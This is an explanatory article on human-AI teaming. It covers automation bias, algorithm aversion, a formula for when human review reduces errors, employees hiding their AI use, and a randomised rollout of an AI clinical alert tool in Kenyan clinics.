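# Human-AI teaming in real organisations: adoption, resistance, over-reliance and adaptation

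## How people rely on machine advice, and why errors of reliance matter for safety

Human-AI teaming means that a person and an AI system work on the same task, usually with the system supplying advice or a draft and the person deciding how to use it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious spots, a social worker sees a risk score beside the notes of a phone call, and a programmer approves changes that a coding tool proposes. Organisations adopt these systems because they are fast and mostly right, and keep people involved to catch the mistakes. This safeguard is called human oversight, and it includes any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system.

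The safeguard works only if people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right output, measured as the share of right outputs that people reject. The same worker can make both errors. Much of what researchers know about them comes from research on factories, aircraft and statistical forecasts done long before current AI.

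### Control rooms and cockpits

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She argued that people do both badly, for reasons that have little to do with laziness.

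Take the watching. Laboratory work on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not cure this, since people can copy down readings and take in none of them. Nor will operators monitor well once the machinery has run acceptably for a long time. The later name for that habit is complacency: reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked. (Approval fatigue is a close relative. It is the declining attention that people give to requests for permission as the number of requests grows.)

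Plants install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then expect the operator to judge whether its decisions are good. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Taking over from an automated system is also hard, because skills decay without practice. After years of monitoring, a once experienced operator may be an inexperienced one when a fault occurs and the process needs unusual handling. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with an automated aid. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who used to control them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have. Her suggestions included a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Because the most successful automated systems rarely need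 human intervention, they may need the most spending on operator training.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If a fault occurs in 1 case in 1,000 and the alarm sounds wrongly in 1% of the rest, operators hear about ten false alarms for every true one and soon learn to ignore the alarm. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can also lead to both misuse and disuse, so what looks like a worker's carelessness may result from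 a designer's or manager's decision.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives cases of both misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation.

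### Automation bias in a simulated flight

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when available evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and commission errors when they follow the aid's recommendation despite contradictory information.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had such an aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100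 such events.

Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), and only one participant resisted every time. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported these percentages.

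Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. Blind faith in the aid does not explain the errors, because the students underestimated its reliability. They put its record of announcing events at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The gain on the 88 events where the aid was right outweighed the losses on the other 12. An organisation that looked only at average performance would have kept the aid and had no reason to notice the new kind of mistake that came with it.

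A second experiment in Skitka's report tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Some flew alone and others in pairs, some were told that they *must* verify every directive, and half saw the word "Verify" on screen with each directive. Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt affected either kind of error, and the instruction to verify had no measurable benefit. Only explicit teaching about omission and commission errors helped. It cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

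Aviation Today also described a simulation with professional pilots rather than students, in which a false engine-fire message appeared. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely too little on machine advice. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to do better, and it often arises after people see the algorithm err. It can lead to worse decisions, because simple statistical formulas have a good record. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

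They ran their own experiments to find out what puts people off machine advice. In the first, 361 participants took the role of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done as students. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others watched a statistical model make the 15 forecasts, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then had to choose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

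In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 participants in total, the model consistently outperformed the humans. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

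Skitka's students followed a wrong cockpit prompt two times in three, while Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good forecasting model after a few misses. The difference is likely due in part to how easily people could see the errors. Dietvorst's participants received the true answer after every forecast, whereas Skitka's students had to check their gauges for it while busy with other tasks. This explanation goes beyond what either experiment tested. If it is right, visible errors should lead to under-reliance and hidden errors to over-reliance, and a workplace can easily have both.

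### When review lowers the number of errors

Some simple algebra shows what a human reviewer has to achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases that it gets right. The catch rate *c* is the share of AI errors that a human reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate *u* is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Without review, the share of errors is 1 − *a*. After review, what remains is the AI errors that the reviewer missed plus the right answers that the reviewer spoiled:

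errors after review = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *a*·*u*

So review lowers the number of errors only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *a*·*u*.

In an invented example, an AI system handles 1,000 cases with 95% accuracy and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 14% of the errors, which is 7, and leaves 43. The same reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 19 errors. The total after review is 62 errors, up from 50. Even a 2% false override rate adds more errors than the reviewer removes, because there are 19 times as many correct answers as wrong ones. To break even, this reviewer would have to catch 38% of the errors.

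| AI accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 2% | 50 | 62 |
| 95% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 44 |
| 99% | 14% | 2% | 10 | 28 |
| 99% | 100% | 2% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.2% | 10 | 7 |

At 99% accuracy, with *u* still at 2%, even a reviewer who catches every error raises the count, because they remove 10 errors and add about 20. Better AI therefore makes the reviewer's job harder, since their overrides have to become more accurate as the system does. A reviewer who accepts every output has *c* = 0 and *u* = 0 and leaves the count unchanged, but the organisation still pays their salary and gets some false assurance.

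Skitka's flight experiment can be used to test the formula on real people. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. From the published averages, students corrected 5.64 of its 12 failures (a catch rate of 47%) and made errors on 4.97 of the 88 events where it was right (5.6%). The 5.6% is a false override rate only if every error after a correct prompt counts as an override, which stretches the term. Together, the students and the aid got 88.67 events right on average, hardly better than the aid's 88 alone.

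A simple count of errors ignores differences in harm. A missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. In the 95% example, the reviewer removes 7 errors and adds 19, so review still reduces total harm if a removed error does, on average, more than 2.7 times the harm of an added one. With the same reviewer and 99% accuracy, the ratio rises to about 14. Even then, review may easily reduce total harm when the errors are rare and grave, provided that the reviewer catches the grave ones, which an overall catch rate does not measure.

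The formula also treats *c* and *u* as fixed, but both vary. A reviewer who overrides more often will tend to catch more errors and spoil more right answers. As the system improves, reviewers become complacent and *c* falls. A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. When they are, the second judgement adds little independent information.

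### Do combinations beat the better partner?

Many laboratory experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled those published between January 2020 and June 2023. From 5,126 papers they kept 74 that reported all three results, which gave them 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

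The human-AI combinations did clearly better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, using only the stronger partner would therefore have produced better results on the outcomes the experimenters measured.

The average combines two opposite results. When the human was the stronger partner, the combination beat both the human and the AI alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81%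 and the combination 90%. In terms of the formula, the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, while the review readers replaced more correct AI answers with wrong ones than they corrected. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

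This is a concern for oversight because the staff's corrections did the most damage where the AI system outperformed the staff, which is also where the case for installing one is strongest. Explanations and displayed confidence levels, two popular remedies, made no significant difference. Assigning each part of the work in advance to whichever partner does it better might help, but only three of the experiments had tried this, and their result was not statistically significant.

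These results may not hold in other settings. About 85% of the effects came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but it could be due to chance. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the settings that researchers chose may not resemble working life. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had turned out right, so participants could not learn when to trust the system. Many workplaces do not give such feedback either. Studies that did give it showed better combined results,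 though the evidence is tentative.

The 2024 figures are dated, since they mostly concern AI from before the generative systems that write text and code. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer, automatically updated synthesis from the same group, finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 effects, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 effects for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison covers far fewer effects because most studies still test whether AI helps people and do not collect the data that would show whether people help the AI.

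### Three claims about scale

A wrong forecast or a missed gauge reading has local effects, but three claims connect such errors to safety when many organisations depend on human review of AI. Laboratory results cannot settle these claims, but evidence from clinics, law offices, software firms and AI companies can support or undermine each one.

**Laws and safety plans rely on human review.** The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Companies that deploy agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or a command line) often have staff approve the risky steps or watch the logs. Each such plan assumes that reviewers will catch a certain share of errors, usually without stating that share. If the real share is low, the organisation lacks protection it is counting on, and people may approve uses they would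 otherwise reject. Assessing these plans therefore requires evidence of how many real errors reviewers catch under an ordinary workload. Review can also be worth having for other reasons, such as making somebody answerable for the decision and allowing a person who notices a run of odd results to switch the system off.

**One model's error repeats in every organisation that uses it.** A second opinion helps because the second doctor probably does not share the first one's weaknesses. If a hundred doctors consult the same model, the same kind of case can go wrong in all their clinics at once, and a second opinion that relies on that model adds little. Local reviewers could stop the error from repeating everywhere, but only if they do not all defer to the model in the same way. A single correction can repair a shared error everywhere, but someone first has to catch it and report it to the people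 who maintain the model.

**People who have lost a skill cannot take over from the system.** Most plans for human oversight assume that people can do the task themselves if the system fails or is withdrawn. Bainbridge's operators could do so because they had run their plants by hand. Staff who no longer practise may also catch fewer of the system's errors, since recognising an error often takes the same knowledge as doing the task. Researchers can test for lost skill by measuring how people perform without the aid before and after they have worked with it, as they have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies. Few organisations have a reason to run that test while the system is working, so the loss can go unnoticed until they need the skill.

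## How employees take up, hide and resist AI at work

An organisation can have someone review AI output only if it knows where its staff use AI. Many employees use tools their employer did not supply, and they do not mention it.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, run by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. The survey ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with about a thousand respondents per country. The researchers matched most national samples to the adult population by age, gender and region. The 32,352 respondents in work, including some self-employed people, also answered questions about AI in their jobs.

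Of these, 58% said they used AI at work regularly, which included using it as little as once every few months. Only 31% used it weekly or daily, and 27% never did. Use was higher in emerging economies (72%) than in advanced ones (49%). Seventy per cent used free public tools such as ChatGPT, while 42% used tools their employer provided (respondents could choose both). Only 41% said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 19% did not know whether it had one.

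In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% in two years.

### What employees admit to

Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they had done various things with AI at work, with answers ranging from "never" through "rarely" to "very often". The headline shares count everyone who did not answer "never".

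| What employees who use AI said they had done at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI | 72% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% |
| Hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own | 57% |
| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 56% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% |

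Of the 66% who had relied on output without evaluating it, 24 points are people who rarely did so, which leaves 42% who did so sometimes or more often. Accepting unchecked output is not necessarily over-reliance, because the output may have been right. The survey cannot show how often employees caught errors, because nobody compared their work with correct answers.

All of this is self-reported. The survey was anonymous, but people may still understate behaviour that makes them look careless, so the true shares could be higher. KPMG helped pay for the research and sells advice on AI governance, which the report recommends. The university team says it conducted the research independently.

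Employees whose organisation banned generative AI were the most likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive material (67%), compared with 56% of those with a policy guiding its use and 33% of those with no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but the evidence for this is weak. Employees with no policy had no AI rules to break, and some employers may have imposed a ban because staff were already pasting customer records into chatbots.

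Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report careless or inappropriate use of AI (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Yet trained employees were also more likely to say they usually engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%). Training may make people more willing to try things, or more able to recognise and admit a lapse, but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

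Concealment may have become less common since then. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. These figures are more recent than the university's but deserve less weight, because WalkMe sells software to companies that are adopting AI.

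### Why staff keep quiet

People who hide their use of AI often have sensible reasons. A Harvard Business Review article, which appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *Por qué los empleados no son transparentes sobre su uso* (2026), drew on interviews and a survey of 604 American employees who used AI at work every day. Some wanted to keep an advantage over colleagues or worried that they had broken company policy. Others expected their manager to give them more work if they showed how much time they had saved. A junior consultant said her colleagues used AI as she did but did not talk about it because they thought it made them look less capable.

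Employees also feared making themselves replaceable. Company AI systems can record prompts and workflows, and the employer can then give a worker's methods to somebody else or automate them. Dan Adika, chief executive of the software vendor WalkMe, told Lichtenberg that once a company has put a team's knowledge into an AI system, it could shrink the team from ten people to three, with two making decisions and one checking the AI's work. An employee who expects this has little reason to document their best prompts.

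Experiments support employees' fear that using AI will make them look bad. Researchers at the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts and hiring managers, and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. The drop in trust was slightly smaller among evaluators who liked technology.

*Psychological Reactions to Subordinates' LLM Use at Work*, a paper by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker in *The Leadership Quarterly*, examines how supervisors react when their staff use AI. The researchers ran five experiments with money at stake and one field study, according to People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers*. In the task described by HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026), participants supervised employees who wrote social media posts,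 and they learned whether each employee had used AI. They could then accept the employee's report of how long the work had taken or ask for verification.

Supervisors trusted the report 68% of the time when the employee had done the work alone, and 24% of the time when the employee had used AI. They trusted employees who had copied from another person even less.

The supervisors were judging a claim about hours, not the quality of the posts, so some of their suspicion may have been reasonable. A person who generated a post in a minute has more room to exaggerate the time it took. Lower trust also went together with worse performance ratings and lower perceived suitability for promotion. In the field study, academic supervisors had less trust in graduate students who used language models more broadly, but this is a correlation, and weaker students might use AI more.

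The loss of trust was about as large when the company had no AI policy as when it banned AI, so an employer that tolerates AI without saying so apparently exposes its staff to much the same suspicion as one that forbids it. The loss was considerably smaller when the company explicitly encouraged AI use. HealthDay reports that some loss remained, while People Matters and the Italian news agency AGI, in *Lavoro* (2026), report that it was no longer statistically significant. Both can be true, because an effect too small to detect in one experiment need not be zero.

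Colleagues can also be harsh on people who use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on the model entirely. Online strangers with no continuing relationship are a poor stand-in for office colleagues, but their willingness to spend money on punishing AI use is stronger evidence of disapproval than a stated dislike.

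### What concealment does to review

When employees hide their use of AI, their organisation's review of AI-assisted work looks more effective than it is. In an invented example, a firm's staff write 400 client reports a month with AI, and 5% of them, or 20, contain an AI error. Staff declare their use of AI on only 160 of the 400, and a reviewer checks those and catches half of the errors in them. If declared and undeclared reports have the same error rate, the reviewer catches only 4 of the 20 faulty reports.

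The 160 declared reports contain 8 errors, so the reviewer catches 4 of them, and the firm believes that its catch rate is 50%. The other 12 errors sit in the 240 reports that nobody knew to check. The real catch rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. If *d* is the share of AI-assisted work that staff declare and *c* is the catch rate on that work, then

catch rate over all AI errors = *d* × *c*

This assumes that errors are equally common in declared and undeclared work and that nobody else checks the undeclared work, though ordinary editing would catch some of its errors. Still, hiring a better reviewer has limited value when staff hide most of their AI use. In the example, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 40% of the errors. Getting staff to declare twice as many reports would catch as many additional errors as doubling the reviewer's catch rate.

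When employees hide their use of AI, errors also become difficult to trace. If a popular chatbot misstates a tax rule, a firm with no record of which reports relied on it cannot go straight to those reports and correct them. It has to search everything or wait for complaints. If two employees have privately asked the same chatbot, their manager may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. When an employee has secretly pasted customer data into a public tool, the firm does not know which customers to warn.

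Lost skill is also harder to see. About half of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they had at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task instead of learning to do it. A manager who sees only the finished work may assume the employee could do it without AI, and could then put that person in charge of checking an AI system's output.

Employers can try to solve this with monitoring. Some require staff to use AI and keep records of who does. These records cover approved tools but miss a chatbot on a personal phone, and similar records made Infobae's employees worry about being replaced. The article recommended giving clear rules, letting employees keep some of the benefit of the time they save, and crediting those who show how they used AI. It warned that a manager's sceptical question in the first thirty seconds can teach staff to hide their methods. These remedies are plausible, and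 the *Leadership Quarterly* result on encouragement supports the first, but a survey of reasons does not show that they work.

### Polished work that somebody else has to check

AI can also shift the work of checking to a colleague who never agreed to do it. "Workslop" is a recent word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks accuracy, substance or proper review. For example, a sender might save an hour by generating a report that the recipient then spends an hour interpreting and checking for made-up figures. A company that measures only the sender's productivity would count this as a gain.

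Good prose used to be a rough sign that its author had spent time on a problem. It is a much weaker sign now that a chatbot can write it in seconds, so recipients have to check the content itself. Those who do not know that AI was involved may not realise they need to. The sender may assume the recipient will check the content, while the recipient assumes the sender already has.

Evidence on how common this is remains limited. HRD's *AI 'workslop' puts leadership trust at risk, report finds* covers a poll of 1,000 workers by the company Zety, in which 55% said they had received workslop from a manager or supervisor. This is a commercial poll, and people may disagree about what counts as workslop. If the figure is even roughly right, though, it suggests a problem for review, because a junior employee may hesitate to send back a manager's report.

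Employees fear their managers' suspicion when they use AI, but they also notice heavy AI use by managers and are suspicious of it. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 95% of respondents found supervisors' messages professional when AI had played a small part in writing them, but only 69–73% did when supervisors had relied on it heavily. Employees often saw heavy use as a sign of laziness or a lack of care, particularly in messages of congratulation.

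How people use AI seems to affect how much they care about the result. Penn State researchers asked professionals to complete writing tasks by hand and with AI. When participants copied AI-generated responses, their sense of owning the work fell by nearly 20% and their sense that it was meaningful fell by 10%. When they used AI to develop their own ideas, the scores were similar to those for work without AI. It seems likely that people check work less carefully when they do not regard it as theirs, but the experiment measured feelings, not errors, so this would need a separate test.

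### Why people resist

Some employees refuse to use AI or use it as little as they can. In *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers*, Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge (2026) attribute this to employees feeling that AI threatens their competence, autonomy and sense of belonging. They argue that this perceived threat leads to disengagement and even covert opposition, and that leaders should start by acknowledging employees' concerns. This advice is useful, but it can lead managers to treat every objection as a feeling to soothe, when many objections are claims about the system or the employer and some of those claims are correct.

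Some employees doubt the quality of AI's work. In the WalkMe survey, 90% of workers felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try, and half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI at work fell meaningfully between 2022 and 2024 in 10 of the 17 countries they compared, while use rose. They think employees had encountered more of the tools' errors and adjusted their expectations. Adika complained to Lichtenberg that people fixate on an AI system's 1% error rate but forgive a human's 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues found this pattern, known as algorithm aversion, in their forecasting experiments. The complaint is convincing only if someone has measured both error rates on the same work.

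Fear for jobs also has some basis in what employers say. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for entry-level staff than for experienced staff. In an experiment within the survey, their willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks needed professional judgement. These findings concern expectations and stated preferences, and Rost and Stephany describe the evidence on actual employment of young workers as contested. They also ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about later generations of plant operators.

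Professionals also object that they may have to answer for decisions they did not really make. A nurse who follows a faulty risk score still has to face the patient, and a nurse who overrides a correct one may have to explain herself to the hospital. A nurses' union might therefore ask for a say before the hospital buys the system, evidence that it works on the hospital's own patients, and protection for members who overrule it in good faith. That protection would give nurses the authority to disagree with the software, which they need if they are supposed to act as a safeguard. Management may still see such demands as delay.

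Unions can also object to AI that managers use on their members. In the Melbourne survey, 42% of employees in organisations with AI said it had increased staff monitoring. For managerial decisions on matters such as hiring or pay, nearly half of respondents preferred a split of 75% human and 25% AI, and only about one in ten wanted AI to dominate. Relatively few wanted AI excluded altogether, so most were asking for control over how it is used.

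When an employee rejects an AI system's output, the effect on safety depends mainly on whether the output was wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer may expose a defect in the system, but if the answer was correct, its benefit is lost, sometimes with serious harm, as when a clinician ignores a correct alert about a patient. Employees may say "I don't trust it" in both cases, so an employer has to check whether the output was right.

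To find out whether staff are right to reject AI suggestions, an employer can record each rejection with a short reason and later check a sample against what turned out to be true. Suppose that staff reject 200 suggestions and a check finds that 120 were wrong. The employer can report those 120 as faults to the people who maintain the system. The other 80 rejections count towards under-reliance, and the reasons recorded for them may show whether staff need training, a clearer display or more time. Simply ordering staff to accept more suggestions would reduce these mistaken rejections but could also prevent many of the correct ones. Employees who never open the tool leave no rejections to check, so the employer has to ask them why they don't use it, and they will answer honestly only if they do not expect to be punished.

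## Kenyan clinics where clinicians first ignored the AI's warnings

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians an AI system that warns them of possible mistakes. Penda checked the warnings and found them generally sound. It also counted how many the clinicians left unresolved, and in the first weeks they left about as many problems uncorrected as colleagues who saw no warnings.

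Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

Penda's system, AI Consult, reverses the usual form of human oversight, because the model checks the officer's work and the officer then judges any warning it gives. An officer under-relies on the system by dismissing a correct warning and over-relies on it by acting on a wrong one.

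### From a button to a traffic light

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinical officer clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined its use from July to September 2024, when officers opened it in 47% of consultations. Doctors practising in Kenya reviewed 1,469 of these visits and judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them. In 62% of the visits, officers changed nothing in response to the advice. In 362 visits, they went ahead with a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful advice.

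The doctors also judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and officers followed it at least in part in 67 of those (58%). The researchers estimate that officers took up only 22% of the beneficial advice, which at face value is a lower rate than for the potentially harmful advice.

The comparison is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement and most were omissions, such as advice that supported an incorrect treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer follows such advice by keeping to the existing plan, whereas following good advice usually means changing it.

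Penda's clinicians also told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not fit their setting, for example when it suggested a drug they could not get. This resembles the algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background and needs no click:

1. The officer types into the patient's electronic record. Whenever they leave one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of each level of alert.
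2. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider.
3. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or leave alone. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer changes the record or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check, and if it has dealt with the problem, the colour will probably turn yellow or green.

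Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Small design choices affected whether officers could use the advice. Penda first tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that officers at a busy clinic could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. With too many such alerts, officers would have learned to click through the pop-ups.

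### Alerts that nobody resolved

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's introduction of the second version at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the officers in each clinic had the tool. For the other half, the model ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging its alerts without displaying them. Penda could therefore compare officers who saw the alerts with officers whose alerts were hidden.

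Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when the model last checked it. The rate started at 35–40% both for officers who saw the alerts and for those who did not. Over the first month, officers who saw the alerts did only slightly better.

Some officers had read the alerts and disagreed, but others did not see them in time. The system had slowed down under so many requests, and red alerts did not always display. Some officers usually wrote up their notes later, so a warning about a drug could arrive after the patient had gone to collect it. Penda's engineers rewrote the software until responses took under three seconds on average.

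Managers reviewed some of the red alerts, found them generally sound, and in March began a campaign to get officers to act on them. They appointed a respected officer in each clinic as a "peer champion", who coached colleagues every week. Branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits, and training sessions covered real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Coaches taught officers to type during the visit and wait for the check before sending the patient on. Each officer also received their own left-in-red rate and rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. Penda publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

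By the end, officers with the tool left 20% of visits in red, while the rate in the comparison group stayed at 40%. Among the 10% of officers with the lowest rates, the rate fell from 20% or less to zero. Among the 10% with the highest rates, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had disengaged altogether.

The improvement cannot be attributed to the coaching alone, because Penda repaired the software over the same weeks and no group received the repaired software without the coaching. The measure is also flawed as a target because the model's only input is the record. An officer can therefore clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's treatment.

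Managers also should not aim for zero unresolved red alerts, because physicians often find no error in the visits that have them. Korom and colleagues had independent physicians look for errors in a sample of visits. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last alert on treatment was red, compared with 34% where it was green. For diagnosis the shares were 46% and 21%, so more than half of the visits with an unresolved red alert on diagnosis had no diagnostic error that the physicians could see. For the choice of tests, the error rates were nearly the same (29% for red and 31% for green), so red alerts on tests were a poor guide to mistakes.

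### What physicians found in the notes

The full study covered 39,849 visits and 106 officers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the notes to rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching |
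|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

From March, officers with the tool made one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14 than those without it. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the first month, when officers left most red alerts unresolved, the reductions in both kinds of error were too small to distinguish from chance.

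Officers with the tool also began to set off fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one part of the record gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among these officers and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, the opposite of deskilling. Officers may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts, and nobody tested how they performed once the tool was gone.

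The better ratings came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, a large difference for a busy clinic.

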